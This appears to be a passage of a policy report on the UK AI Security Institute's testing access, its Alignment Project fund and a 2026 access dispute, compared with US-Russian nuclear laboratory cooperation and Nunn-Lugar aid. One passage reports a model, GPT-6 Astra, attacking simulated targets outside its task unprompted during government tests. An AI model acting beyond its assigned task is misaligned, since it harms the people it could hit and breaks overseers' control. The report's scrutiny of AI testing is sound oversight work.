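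DSIT's admission covers only its own trials, and the government was already using OpenAI's models in software for civil servants before Kyle signed the agreement. Valliance also has a commercial interest in the idea that government needs help with delivery. Still, seven months without a trial is a poor result for an agreement that ministers had promoted as a way to transform public services.

UK AISI's safeguard testing probably moved faster because OpenAI had a product to launch and the institute had people ready to attack it. The memorandum, by contrast, named broad areas of public life without giving each a team or a deadline. A deal the government signed with Google Cloud the same month at least set a target of training 100,000 civil servants in AI and other digital services, which outsiders can check later.

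### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research by outside scientists. It announced the fund in summer 2025 and awarded the first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the available funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or an average of about £450,000 per project. Researchers can receive up to £1 million each.

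The Alignment Project lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and charitable funders among its other backers. More than one organisation handles the funding. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funded the Canadian winners through its own programme, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute where two of the winners work. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers OpenAI's $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). A funder can therefore support a shared programme and still pay researchers in its usual way.

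The institute oversees the choice of projects and arranges computing power and mentoring. OpenAI said its contribution would fund more of the approved teams but would not affect which ones the institute chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The rule is sensible, although about a fifth of the money comes from a company whose models the institute tests.

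It is unclear how much remains for later grants. The government said in February that £27 million would be "made available through the fund", but the project's website says the first round alone awarded more than that. If the website is right, the second round, planned for summer 2026, needed new money.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. They would rather it support British testing firms and study how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. Their worry about staff time is reasonable, but the fund is less vulnerable than model testing if a company stops sharing unreleased models with the institute, because scientists who already have grants can mostly continue their work.

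### The break in access in September 2026

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 at about the same time without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that Anthropic had not shared the model with any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

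On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the office of Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The official's claim is hard to reconcile with Astra, unless American agencies had already reviewed that model.

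It is also unclear whether the White House was behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. Anthropic launched the model three weeks before Politico's story, so LBC's account can be correct only if Washington had made an earlier request.

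On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

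Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days, and Narayan did not say whether the institute had received that model. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so the actual gap may have been shorter or longer than 17 days.

Without the companies' help, UK AISI could still test models that anyone can download. It has found that two leading Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute would therefore still know what many attackers could use, but it would lose its early warning of what was coming next.

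### Did unwelcome findings cost the institute its access?

The institute had been reporting problems to the companies long before September. By May it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude. Anthropic still let it work on later models such as Fable. OpenAI provided Astra for testing a few months after the red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

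UK AISI published unflattering findings on Astra on 28 September. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the model had sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its task, unprompted. Politico had reported the White House's request four days before the findings were published, so their publication cannot have caused the request. OpenAI or American officials may have seen the results in advance, but no account of the dispute suggests that they were the reason. Two weeks after publication, Narayan announced that access was back.

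Washington's wish to control American technology explains the break better than anger at the institute does. Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation from Mythos 5.1, and British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. A company that wanted to punish the institute could, for example, give testers a few days with a model when they needed weeks, and the public would probably not find out.

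The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a broader complaint in 2024 about testing "without teeth". Its *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Security Institute the early access it had requested. Critics can also reasonably argue that an institute that needs a company's next model has a motive to tone down its criticism of the current one, and that its staff might do so without anyone telling them to. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because, as Mint's *AI oversight* notes, staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

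The Astra report is the best evidence against the concern that UK AISI softens its findings to keep its access to models. The institute published it while its access to new models was in doubt, when a timid institute would have waited. Still, one frank report does not rule out milder wording elsewhere. In a polite letter about Mythos 5.1, De Zoete stressed that the institute was in "daily conversation" with Anthropic, though that may have been ordinary diplomacy.

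The institute does not seem to have answered the charge of softness directly. Its spokesperson told ITPro that it works closely with the companies "while building our own rigorous scientific understanding" of their systems. Mint's columnist thought the institute was more credible than private testers because it has no commercial conflicts of interest. It sells nothing to the companies, but it depends on them for models and on OpenAI for part of its research fund.

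In November 2026 a Commons committee proposed a law to reduce that dependence. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. UK AISI would supply technical evidence but not enforce the rules. That separation might let its scientists keep an informal relationship with the companies, although the companies' engineers may be less open with testers whose evidence could stop a launch.

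A British law would also offer limited protection against a repeat of September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government told an American company to withhold the model, the company might launch it in Britain late or not at all.

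## American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, 1988–2016

UK AISI seems to have lost access to new models in September 2026 because of a decision in Washington. Joint work between the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories also depended on government decisions, since both governments had to approve everything the scientists did together. The scientists first collaborated in 1988, while each side was still designing weapons to use against the other. Thousands of specialists eventually took part in this "lab-to-lab cooperation", according to a memo by the researcher Alla Kassianova for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. By the end of 2014 the work had almost stopped.

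Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the cooperation began, edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history with accounts by more than 100 participants. In an outside review, *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Roth (2016) considered it by far the most comprehensive of the few firsthand sources. The contributors were generally proud of the cooperation and wanted it to resume. Officials who had thought it dangerous or wasteful had less reason to contribute.

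### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not specify how either country could check the yield (explosive power) of the other's tests. Each estimated yields from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres, and each accused the other of cheating. About 160 such claims were on file in Geneva, and the US Senate had still not ratified the treaty more than ten years after Nixon signed it.

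President Reagan proposed a more accurate method in 1984, but it required foreign scientists to work at the test site itself. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep using seismic waves. Don Eilers, who helped develop the new method, described a year and a half of talks in which the delegations basically looked at one another across the table (*Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table of American participants, Los Alamos Science, 1996). In 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, which would try the method on two real tests, one in each country, with both sides measuring both explosions. The participants disagree about who thought of it. The Russians believe they did, while the American ambassador remembered the idea coming up over a cup of tea in Washington.

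For each test, engineers drilled a second hole near the one that held the nuclear device and ran a cable down it. When the device exploded, a shock wave spread through the rock and along the cable, and instruments recorded the wave's speed. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, but the speed also depends on the rock. Scientists therefore tested samples from the point of the explosion, modeled how that rock responded to shocks, and used the model to calculate the yield. The two sides compared their rock measurements in July 1988 and were relieved to find they matched.

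The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*. The two sides' yield calculations agreed well. The treaty finally came into force in December 1990.

The cables created a secrecy problem because they might also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed how the device worked. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific leader of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, told Hecker (2023), in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, that his side had found it hard even to explain this worry without revealing secret information. The scientists then realised that they did not need the high-frequency part of the signal to measure the yield, so they could filter it out. The NNSA had a similar difficulty when it helped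 Anthropic build its nuclear classifier.

Some American and Soviet weapons scientists had read each other's published papers for decades. But the Soviet authorities had rarely let theirs meet foreigners, and those who did had to pretend to work for civilian institutes. In 1988, scientists from the two countries spent months at each other's test sites. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them. Hecker (2017) recalled that Mikhailov later judged the main result of the experiment to be the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, more than any monitoring technique. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992, so the cooperation had a powerful supporter in the Russian government.

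### From Soviet offers to the directors' visits

The Soviet scientists were keener than the Americans to continue. During the Nevada test one of them suggested to Hecker that they do joint scientific experiments next. In 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at the laboratory in Sarov where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb, wrote to Max Fowler of Los Alamos to propose a joint programme. Fowler took the letter home but had no way to respond. The two main Soviet weapons laboratories were in Sarov and Snezhinsk, cities that did not appear on Soviet maps. In 1990 both laboratories let in American weapons scientists for the first time and gave them lists of topics to work on together.

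Los Alamos drew up a step-by-step plan for cooperation in December 1990 and sent it to President George H. W. Bush's National Security Council. The council was preoccupied with the Gulf War, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months. Washington became interested only when the Soviet Union was collapsing and Bush feared that its weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. In December 1991 James Watkins, the energy secretary, asked the directors of the American laboratories how to keep those scientists at home. Hecker suggested asking the people who ran the Russian laboratories.

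Two months later the directors of the Sarov and Snezhinsk laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives. Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, went to Russia later in February. The four laboratories drafted a protocol at Snezhinsk in one day. It covered scientific experiments as well as warhead security, dismantlement and the prevention of unauthorised use.

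The scientists' protocol went much further than the US government would allow. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff had declared that it did not exist and thrown it in the wastebasket. Watkins permitted only fundamental science. Everything else had to go through the slower process used for Nunn–Lugar aid, which involved several government departments.

### The magnetic field experiments

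The first joint projects used generators that both Los Alamos and Sarov knew how to build. In these generators, high explosives squeeze a magnetic field into a smaller space, making it extremely strong for an instant. Los Alamos had spent nearly $300,000 in the early 1980s copying one of Pavlovskii's designs. Years later, during a visit between the laboratories, Pavlovskii asked why the Americans hadn't ordered one from him.

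Los Alamos and Sarov signed their first contracts in October 1992. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for the test of a large generator at Sarov and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the two teams would use in New Mexico. The Energy Department supported the work but did not fund it, and did not want money from the American weapons programme to go to Russia. Hecker therefore used his laboratory's discretionary research money. Steve Younger, who led the project, and his colleague John Shaner designed the contracts so that Los Alamos paid only after Sarov had delivered, which meant nobody could complain that an advance had disappeared. Los Alamos did not try to track how Sarov spent its earnings.

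Payment on delivery reassured Washington but was hard on Sarov, where staff were missing pay cheques as prices soared. In June 1992 the laboratory's director, Vladimir Belugin, told Younger that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything". In August 1993 he said Sarov had still received no American money and could not buy medical supplies for its children. Younger told Senator Pete Domenici about this, and Domenici helped secure $35 million for a programme to find commercial work for former Soviet weapons scientists. The money did not arrive until the end of the 1994 financial year.

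The first joint experiment finally took place at Sarov on 22 September 1993, with a Russian generator and American instruments. The next month, eight Russians went to Los Alamos. The joint team measured the critical magnetic field of a high-temperature superconductor (the field strength at which it stops carrying current without resistance) and how it varied with temperature. Los Alamos had never let Russians do experiments inside its security fence.

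In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed a broader contract, capped at $2 million, that settled the legal details for all the laboratories' scientific work, so a new project needed as little as two pages of paperwork. The two laboratories carried out six more series of experiments over the next two years, and their work on strong magnetic fields lasted 15 years. Roth reported that they jointly produced more than 400 research papers and conference presentations. That output is firmer evidence of collaboration than the participants' warm memories, but it doesn't show whether the science improved security.

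### How they protected secrets

Younger had to refuse some of Sarov's early proposals. At a meeting in Moscow in May 1992, Pavlovskii handed him a list of topics and asked for comments by the next morning. Younger crossed out large sections because some topics were too sensitive and others were classified. Participants from both countries later insisted that "we always knew where the boundary was" (quoted by Kassianova). Pavlovskii's list suggests that the two sides at first drew the boundary in slightly different places, or that the Russians were testing how far the Americans would go.

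The Russians limited where American visitors could go and how much they were told. In 1993 the Americans saw Sarov's large generator, which was in one of the most secure buildings on the site. Burly Russian technicians surrounded them and bumped into anyone who strayed too far from the generator. When the veteran weapons designer Arkady Brish went to lecture on safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, Mikhailov told him to explain the broad approach and leave out the specifics.

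The Russians opened up about some sensitive subjects over time. In February 1992 Hecker asked his hosts how they would find out within a couple of hours whether any of their plutonium was missing, and was met with a "stony silence". In June 1994 Sarov signed a contract with Los Alamos to build a demonstration system for tracking such materials, and it was working by January 1995. Rodion Voznyuk, of the Snezhinsk laboratory, thought the early workshops had helped bring about this sort of change because Russian security officers could watch the scientists talk without breaking any rules.

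Hecker (2016) claimed that the Russian nuclear complex lost no secrets during these years. Outsiders cannot verify this, since a government that discovered a leak might well keep it secret.

### The warhead safety agreement

In December 1992, Russian weapons experts visiting Los Alamos asked for a private conversation about taking nuclear warheads apart. They said the work was on schedule, but problems might slow it down and the Americans might be able to help. The American scientists passed the request to officials in Washington, who were slow to respond.

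Without waiting for an answer, Sandia set up a $1 million account from its own weapons budget and organised safety seminars with the Russians, with the State Department's permission. David Nokes, who ran the programme, recalled that nobody in Washington was willing to say no to it. By the end of September 1993, Sandia and its partners had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000, and had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists. When the governments began to negotiate a formal agreement in February 1994, they needed only three rounds of talks, which Paul White of Los Alamos credited to the trust the scientists had already built. The governments signed the agreement that December, and it took effect on 1 June 1995.

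*Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (Governments of the United States and the Russian Federation, 1994) limited the exchange to three subjects: dismantling warheads safely, making them safer and more secure through measures outside the warhead, and deciding what information about their design was fit to publish. The two sides could exchange only unclassified information, but either could mark what it supplied as sensitive. The recipient then had to limit who saw it and keep it from third parties, even after the agreement ended. Neither country could sue the other over damage it suffered from using the information it received.

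The agreement gave the work little financial or political protection. All activity was "subject to the availability of funding", and each government would normally pay its own costs. A steering committee that included both defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus, so any member could block a project. The agreement would expire after five years unless both governments renewed it in writing, and either could leave with six months' notice.

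Russia could not afford its share in the 1990s, and the United States paid for most of the work. Olga Vorontsova, of the Sarov laboratory, said that this inequality hung over the relationship "like the sword of Damocles", although Sarov funded some of the projects itself.

The scientists held their first workshop under the agreement by the end of November 1995. The Russians had raised the safety of dismantling warheads in December 1992, but the two sides did not hold a formal exchange on it until June 2000. At that meeting, in Sarov, specialists from Livermore described a solvent that could dissolve explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead, and the Russians announced that the United States had given them a gift.

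Sandia and VNIIA, a weapons institute in Moscow, each developed a system for monitoring a warhead inside its container, then swapped systems and tested each other's. They later tested the Russian system in storage, on a road vehicle and on a train at a Russian military research centre in St Petersburg. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA believed it was the only project under the agreement in which both countries' military agencies actively participated.

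### The decline before 2014

The two governments renewed the agreement in 2000 and widened its scope, but the work was already becoming harder to arrange. Jerry Freedman, a Sandia engineer who spent ten years at the Energy Department, said the money and the list of permitted topics were clearly shrinking by the start of the 2003 fiscal year.

Much of the work Freedman handled came under another document, the Moscow Protocol of June 1996. In it the two sides promised an "enhanced program" of technical exchanges between the weapons laboratories, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023). Officials did not regard the protocol as a formal agreement between governments. Worries about liability for accidents or damage made both sides reluctant to approve contracts, and the Russians insisted on a more formal agreement.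 Eventually the scientists were left with annual meetings, where they presented papers and kept in touch but had no contracts for joint work.

The warhead safety agreement expired in June 2005. Kassianova wrote that Russia had chosen not to extend it.

Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice-president who had set up the $1 million account, put much of the blame for the decline on his own country. He thought the US government had become too involved and had wasted money, and that companies and former officials had tried to profit from the Russians. In his view, this behaviour and a series of broken commitments had encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line. He was defending the approach his own laboratory had pioneered, but his account is more credible because he was also criticising his own side.

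Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA when the joint work began, said that his institute was first attracted by curiosity and by money, since even a small American contract was a great help. As its finances improved, the institute became more interested in scientific problems, but by then, in the early 2000s, the joint work was slowing down.

### The breakdown of 2014–2016

In September 2013 US energy secretary Ernest Moniz signed an agreement on nuclear and energy research with Sergei Kirienko, the head of Rosatom, the state company that had replaced Russia's atomic ministry. The agreement could have given the laboratories a new legal basis for joint science, but Russia annexed Crimea six months later.

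According to *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of Hecker's book, from February 2014 both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or to let them attend each other's conferences. Washington said it was willing to continue joint work on security but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy, while Moscow welcomed work in those two fields but no longer wanted American help with the security of its own nuclear sites. Hecker thought each government was wrong to regard the kind of cooperation the other wanted as a favour to the other side. The research agreement remained in force, but the governments did not use it.

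Russia and the United States blamed each other for the disruption to their nuclear cooperation. In December 2014 Russia ended the joint projects to secure nuclear material at its sites. The next month Rosatom said that the US Energy Department had cancelled visits by scientists earlier in 2014, and that such work should not depend on changes in politics, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, replied that the United States would very much like to continue. American officials blamed Russia's actions in Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, said in October 2014 that events there had "put a damper on lab-to-lab engagements" and that Moscow was reviewing whether and how to continue.

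Rosatom said the cancelled visits would have dealt with nuclear security and safety. If that is correct, Washington was holding back some of the work it claimed to want. Klotz's remark is consistent with this, because he listed securing and tracking nuclear material among the areas that had suffered, but he did not say which government had stopped which work. Roth spread the blame more evenly, writing that the United States cut off nuclear energy cooperation over Ukraine and that Russia then cut off security cooperation, partly in response and partly because of long-standing disagreements over how to carry it out.

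In autumn 2016 Russia suspended the 2013 research agreement. It also suspended an agreement to dispose of surplus plutonium and ended one on converting Russian research reactors to safer fuel. Hecker reported that President Putin blamed hostile American actions and demanded that the United States reduce NATO's forces in eastern Europe, repeal a law that imposed sanctions on Russian officials, and compensate Russia for other sanctions. Putin attached these conditions to the plutonium agreement, so they may not fully explain why he suspended the research agreement. Roth considered the practical effect of suspending the research agreement negligible because no joint research was taking place.

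### Did shared science create the trust?

Hecker believes cooperation on security was possible only because the scientists had first done science together. Science gave them a common language and a reason to respect each other, and the resulting trust made it easier to discuss warheads and plutonium. His best evidence is the change at Sarov from silence in 1992 to a contract in 1994. Official talks on controlling nuclear material had stalled in the meantime, and the laboratories restarted them through people who knew each other from the magnetic field experiments.

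But the scientists started with fundamental science because it was all Watkins allowed, not because they thought it would build trust. They had wanted to work on warheads and security from the beginning. The laboratories' contracts were also simpler than the government programmes, which could explain some of their success with nuclear material.

In 1992 Sandia and Rady Ilkaev, who later headed the Sarov laboratory, were designing a container for the plutonium cores of Russian warheads. They had to discuss the cores' size and heat output more than a year before the first joint physics experiment. Ilkaev drew the opposite lesson from Hecker, concluding that success in such a sensitive area showed the two countries could work together in every other field of science. The Joint Verification Experiment, which first brought the scientists together, was also an arms control project. The trust seems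 to have come from solving difficult technical problems together, whether or not they were scientific.

Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had carried one of Sarov's first written proposals home from Moscow in 1991, was more critical of his own government. Early in Barack Obama's presidency he argued that the United States had rebuffed Russian proposals and not kept its promises of wider collaboration. He thought this might be making Russia reluctant to cooperate in larger programmes and could even encourage it to resume nuclear testing. One of his examples was a series of five computing workshops, which ended after 1997 when an Energy Department official stopped paying for them, for reasons the Russians could not understand.

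Freedman described a similar disappointment. After Mikhailov met the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the Russians believed that the United States would give them modern high-speed computers. American rules prohibited the export of such machines, so the Russians never received them, and they resented it for years. Several participants agree that incidents like these caused real damage. However, Belugin was already complaining about American promises in 1992, and the cooperation still grew for years afterwards, while Sarov needed the money.

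Perhaps the work lasted only as long as Russia was poor and both governments wanted it. Hecker partly accepted this in *Nuclear cooperation essential*. He wrote that the two governments' interests had converged after the Cold War, which made the cooperation possible, and that growing political differences over the previous 10 to 15 years had hindered it. Russia's poverty helps explain why it accepted American help with security in the 1990s but refused it in 2014.

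Poverty is a weaker explanation for the joint scientific research. Soviet scientists were proposing joint experiments in 1989, when shortages and late wages were already a problem but the economy had not yet collapsed. The Russian government was still interested in joint research in 2014, when it could afford to fund its own. The research stopped because it needed both governments' approval and the US government withheld it.

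Trust between the scientists sped up the work when their governments allowed it, as the quick negotiations in 1994 showed, but the scientists could not use that trust to get permission. Hecker had planned to edit *Doomed to Cooperate* with Avrorin and Ilkaev and publish it in English and Russian. In 2015 the two Russians told him that political circumstances "would no longer allow" them to produce a single book, and they prepared a separate Russian edition.

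## Nunn–Lugar aid and the Moscow science centre, 1991–2015

The first contracts between the American and Russian weapons laboratories were worth about $100,000 each. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the Pentagon could spend up to $400 million a year on helping the former Soviet republics dismantle and guard their weapons. The programme was better known as Nunn–Lugar, after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By June 1994, two and a half years after Congress created the programme, the Pentagon had paid out only about $50 million.

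### What Congress approved and what the Pentagon spent

Congress passed the law in November 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Mikhail Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons, according to the opening findings of U.S. Congress' *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were about to inherit some 30,000 nuclear weapons and at least 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The law allowed the Pentagon to help destroy such weapons, move and store them safely, and keep them from spreading to other countries. The Pentagon gave the four governments almost no cash and instead bought them equipment and services, such as cranes, cutting tools and training.

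The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, tracked the spending closely. The table uses figures from GAO's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993), its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports of October 1994, June 1995 and September 1996, and a 1997 review. A department obligates money when it signs a contract or otherwise commits itself to pay, and disburses it when it pays the bill.

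| Date | Approved by Congress so far | Obligated | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | Up to $800 million | $20 million | Not given |
| June 1994 | Over $1 billion | $223 million | $50 million |
| May 1995 | Up to $1.25 billion | $599 million | $177 million |
| August 1996 | About $1.5 billion | Over $1 billion | $571 million |
| July 1997 | Over $1.8 billion | Over $1.4 billion | Not given |

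The last column understates the programme's progress, because the Pentagon often paid contractors long after they had done the work. In March 1995 GAO checked 18 projects that made up 85% of the budget and found that contractors had done work worth $206 million, almost twice what the Pentagon had recorded as paid. Even $206 million was less than a fifth of what Congress had approved by then.

The programme sent 185 government and laboratory staff on 343 trips to the former Soviet Union in 1992, its first year, at a cost of about $1.7 million. By the end of January 1993, its main results in Russia were 250 sets of surplus armoured blankets, which protect warheads during transport, and six sets of emergency equipment.

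### Why the money moved slowly

For the programme's first two years, Congress funded it only by letting the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million a year from other defence accounts. The programme's managers had to find parts of the Pentagon that could give up funds, and they had trouble doing this for projects worth $310 million in the 1993 financial year. The permission to transfer money also expired after two years. At the end of September 1993 the programme lost access to $212 million, more than half of its first year's allowance, which its managers had not used in time. They blamed slow negotiations and changing projects. Starting in the 1994 financial year, Congress appropriated money directly to the programme, and obligations then rose quickly.

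The president also had to certify to Congress every year that each recipient was committed to meeting conditions listed in the U.S. Code. These included obeying arms control agreements, helping Americans verify the destruction of weapons, not reusing material from dismantled warheads in new ones, and respecting human rights. A separate condition in the 1996 defence law cost Russia $60 million because the president could not certify that it was meeting certain international obligations on weapons. The Pentagon had meant to spend the money on destroying Russian chemical weapons, but used it to dismantle missiles and bombers in the other three countries. Requiring certification gave Congress some influence over Russia, but it also delayed the destruction of weapons that Congress wanted destroyed. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that analysts were still debating the president's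 power to waive certification so that work could continue.

The law directed officials to use American technology and expertise where feasible, especially from private companies, according to the U.S. Code (2004). This helped win votes in Congress, but American equipment did not always suit Russian conditions. The Pentagon first tried to adapt surplus American railcars to carry warheads on Russian railways. When that proved too difficult, it spent two years developing kits to improve Russia's own railcars. Russia also rejected the American method of burning rocket fuel to dispose of it. GAO did not list the rule among the causes of delay, so the rule may have had little effect.

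Each country also had to agree to terms on liability, tax and inspection before work could begin. American companies did not want to be sued if, for example, a tank of rocket fuel exploded. The recipient might try to tax imported equipment, and the Americans wanted to inspect how it was used. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin settled the general terms for Russia in an umbrella agreement at their summit in June 1992. But individual projects needed further agreements, and the programme had 38 of these with the four countries by 1995. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign one on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million. GAO did not separate the time spent on liability and tax from the time spent on everything else.

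### The storage site at Mayak

The delays were easiest to see at Mayak, in the Urals, where Russia wanted a building to store 50,000 containers of plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads. The Pentagon agreed to help with the design in October 1992. In 1994 Russia changed the design without consulting the Americans, making about 30% of their work on it useless. That September the Americans stopped sending construction equipment until Russia explained the change, and shipments resumed in March 1995. Russia was also reluctant to let them survey the site for radiation, although a nuclear accident had contaminated much of the area in 1957.

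The Americans caused some of the delay. They had promised containers for the building, but one failed a test in December 1994 and engineers had to change the design. An independent analysis found both technical and managerial faults. Russian officials told GAO they were unhappy about the wait.

Construction was under way by September 1996, but the two governments still had not agreed how Americans would verify what Russia stored in the building. The Pentagon wanted reasonable assurance that the material came from dismantled weapons and would not be used in new ones. Russia had agreed in principle but wanted similar access to American sites. American officials replied that the United States had earned its access by paying for the building. Broader talks on mutual inspections might have settled the matter, but they stopped in late 1995.

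The Pentagon planned to spend at least $185 million on the store at Mayak. GAO warned that the United States might have to choose between abandoning the building half-finished and accepting less access than it wanted, and suggested that Congress release money only as the talks progressed. A Pentagon official thought the details could wait, because even a partly built store would help protect the material if Russia finished it alone. His argument is reasonable if theft is the main danger, but weaker if the purpose is to make sure Russia never reuses the plutonium, because Russia would own the store and could take the plutonium out.

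### Did the delay do much harm?

The delay mattered most in Ukraine, which lacked the money and equipment to dismantle its missiles. Ukrainian officials told GAO that they could not continue without American help. Cranes, vehicles, fuel and batteries from the programme helped Ukraine remove warheads from its missiles, and by April 1995 it had returned about 700 warheads, 40% of the total, to Russia.

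Russia could do much of the dismantling alone. The Pentagon said the programme had helped eliminate about 630 missile launchers and bombers in the former Soviet Union, but Russia had eliminated more than 400 of them before the first American dismantling equipment arrived in September 1994. Russia also refused help dismantling the warheads. When GAO asked how many weapons American equipment had destroyed, Pentagon officials said the number might be impossible to work out.

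The Pentagon and the State Department replied that GAO was ignoring the programme's political effect. They argued that the promise of aid had helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up nuclear weapons, and GAO did not dispute that this effect existed. If the two departments are right, the programme achieved something important before it spent much money. However, such a promise works only while the other side expects the aid to arrive.

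Some deliveries came too late for their original purpose. The armoured blankets began to reach Russia in July 1992, shortly after it had finished withdrawing its short-range nuclear weapons from the other republics. But Russia later used the blankets to wrap 600 long-range warheads from Ukraine.

### Two channels for securing nuclear material

The Soviet Union left hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium directly usable in a bomb at 80 to 100 sites, mostly in Russia. Staff tracked the material on paper and could not quickly tell whether any was missing. Many sites also lacked detectors to catch a person carrying it out. The Pentagon tried to fix these problems through agreements between the US and Russian governments. From 1994, the US Energy Department's laboratories also worked directly with the people who ran Russian nuclear sites.

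| | Government channel in Russia | Laboratory channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Experts from the two governments discussed the subject in May and June 1992 | 1994 |
| Main Russian partners | The atomic energy ministry and the nuclear regulator | Staff at civilian and weapons-related sites |
| Money | $45 million planned; $20.3 million obligated and $0.6 million paid by May 1995 | A budget of $15 million for the 1995 financial year |
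| Early sites | Facilities with low-risk material | Sarov, then a site with material usable in bombs |
| Results by June 1995 | No project complete | A demonstration system at Sarov, and better controls at one working site |

By June 1994, when Sarov agreed to build its demonstration system, the government channel had paid out only $150,000 in Russia. The ministry kept Americans working through that channel away from the most dangerous material. It also resisted giving more power to the regulator, which had no legal authority to enforce rules.

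The government channel had a harder task than the laboratory channel. The laboratories had to make equipment work at a few places where both sides already knew each other, while the Pentagon was trying to help Russia build a national system of rules, inspections and records, which would have been slow under any management. Both channels needed the same ministry's permission. In 1995 it agreed to open five important sites to the government channel, perhaps partly because the laboratories had shown that such work could be done without losing secrets.

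In at least one case, moving nuclear material was faster than protecting it where it was. In 1994 the United States flew 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire. Three departments shared the cost, and the Pentagon used some Nunn–Lugar money for its share. The operation was possible only because Kazakhstan was willing to give up the uranium.

In the 1996 financial year, the Energy Department took over the government channel from the Pentagon, which put a programme that had begun as two competing efforts under one manager. The department planned to improve controls at all 80 to 100 sites by 2002, for about $500 million. The two departments' combined spending rose from $41 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996, according to *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation*, a 2005 article in Nonproliferation Review.

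### Scientists or officials in charge?

The 2005 article tries to explain why this work grew quickly in the 1990s and then stagnated. It argues that the programme faltered from the late 1990s mainly because bureaucratic control had grown too strong in both countries. It proposes that officials should set the goals, raise the money and coordinate the work, while scientists make the technical plans, win their partners' trust and supervise the work on site.

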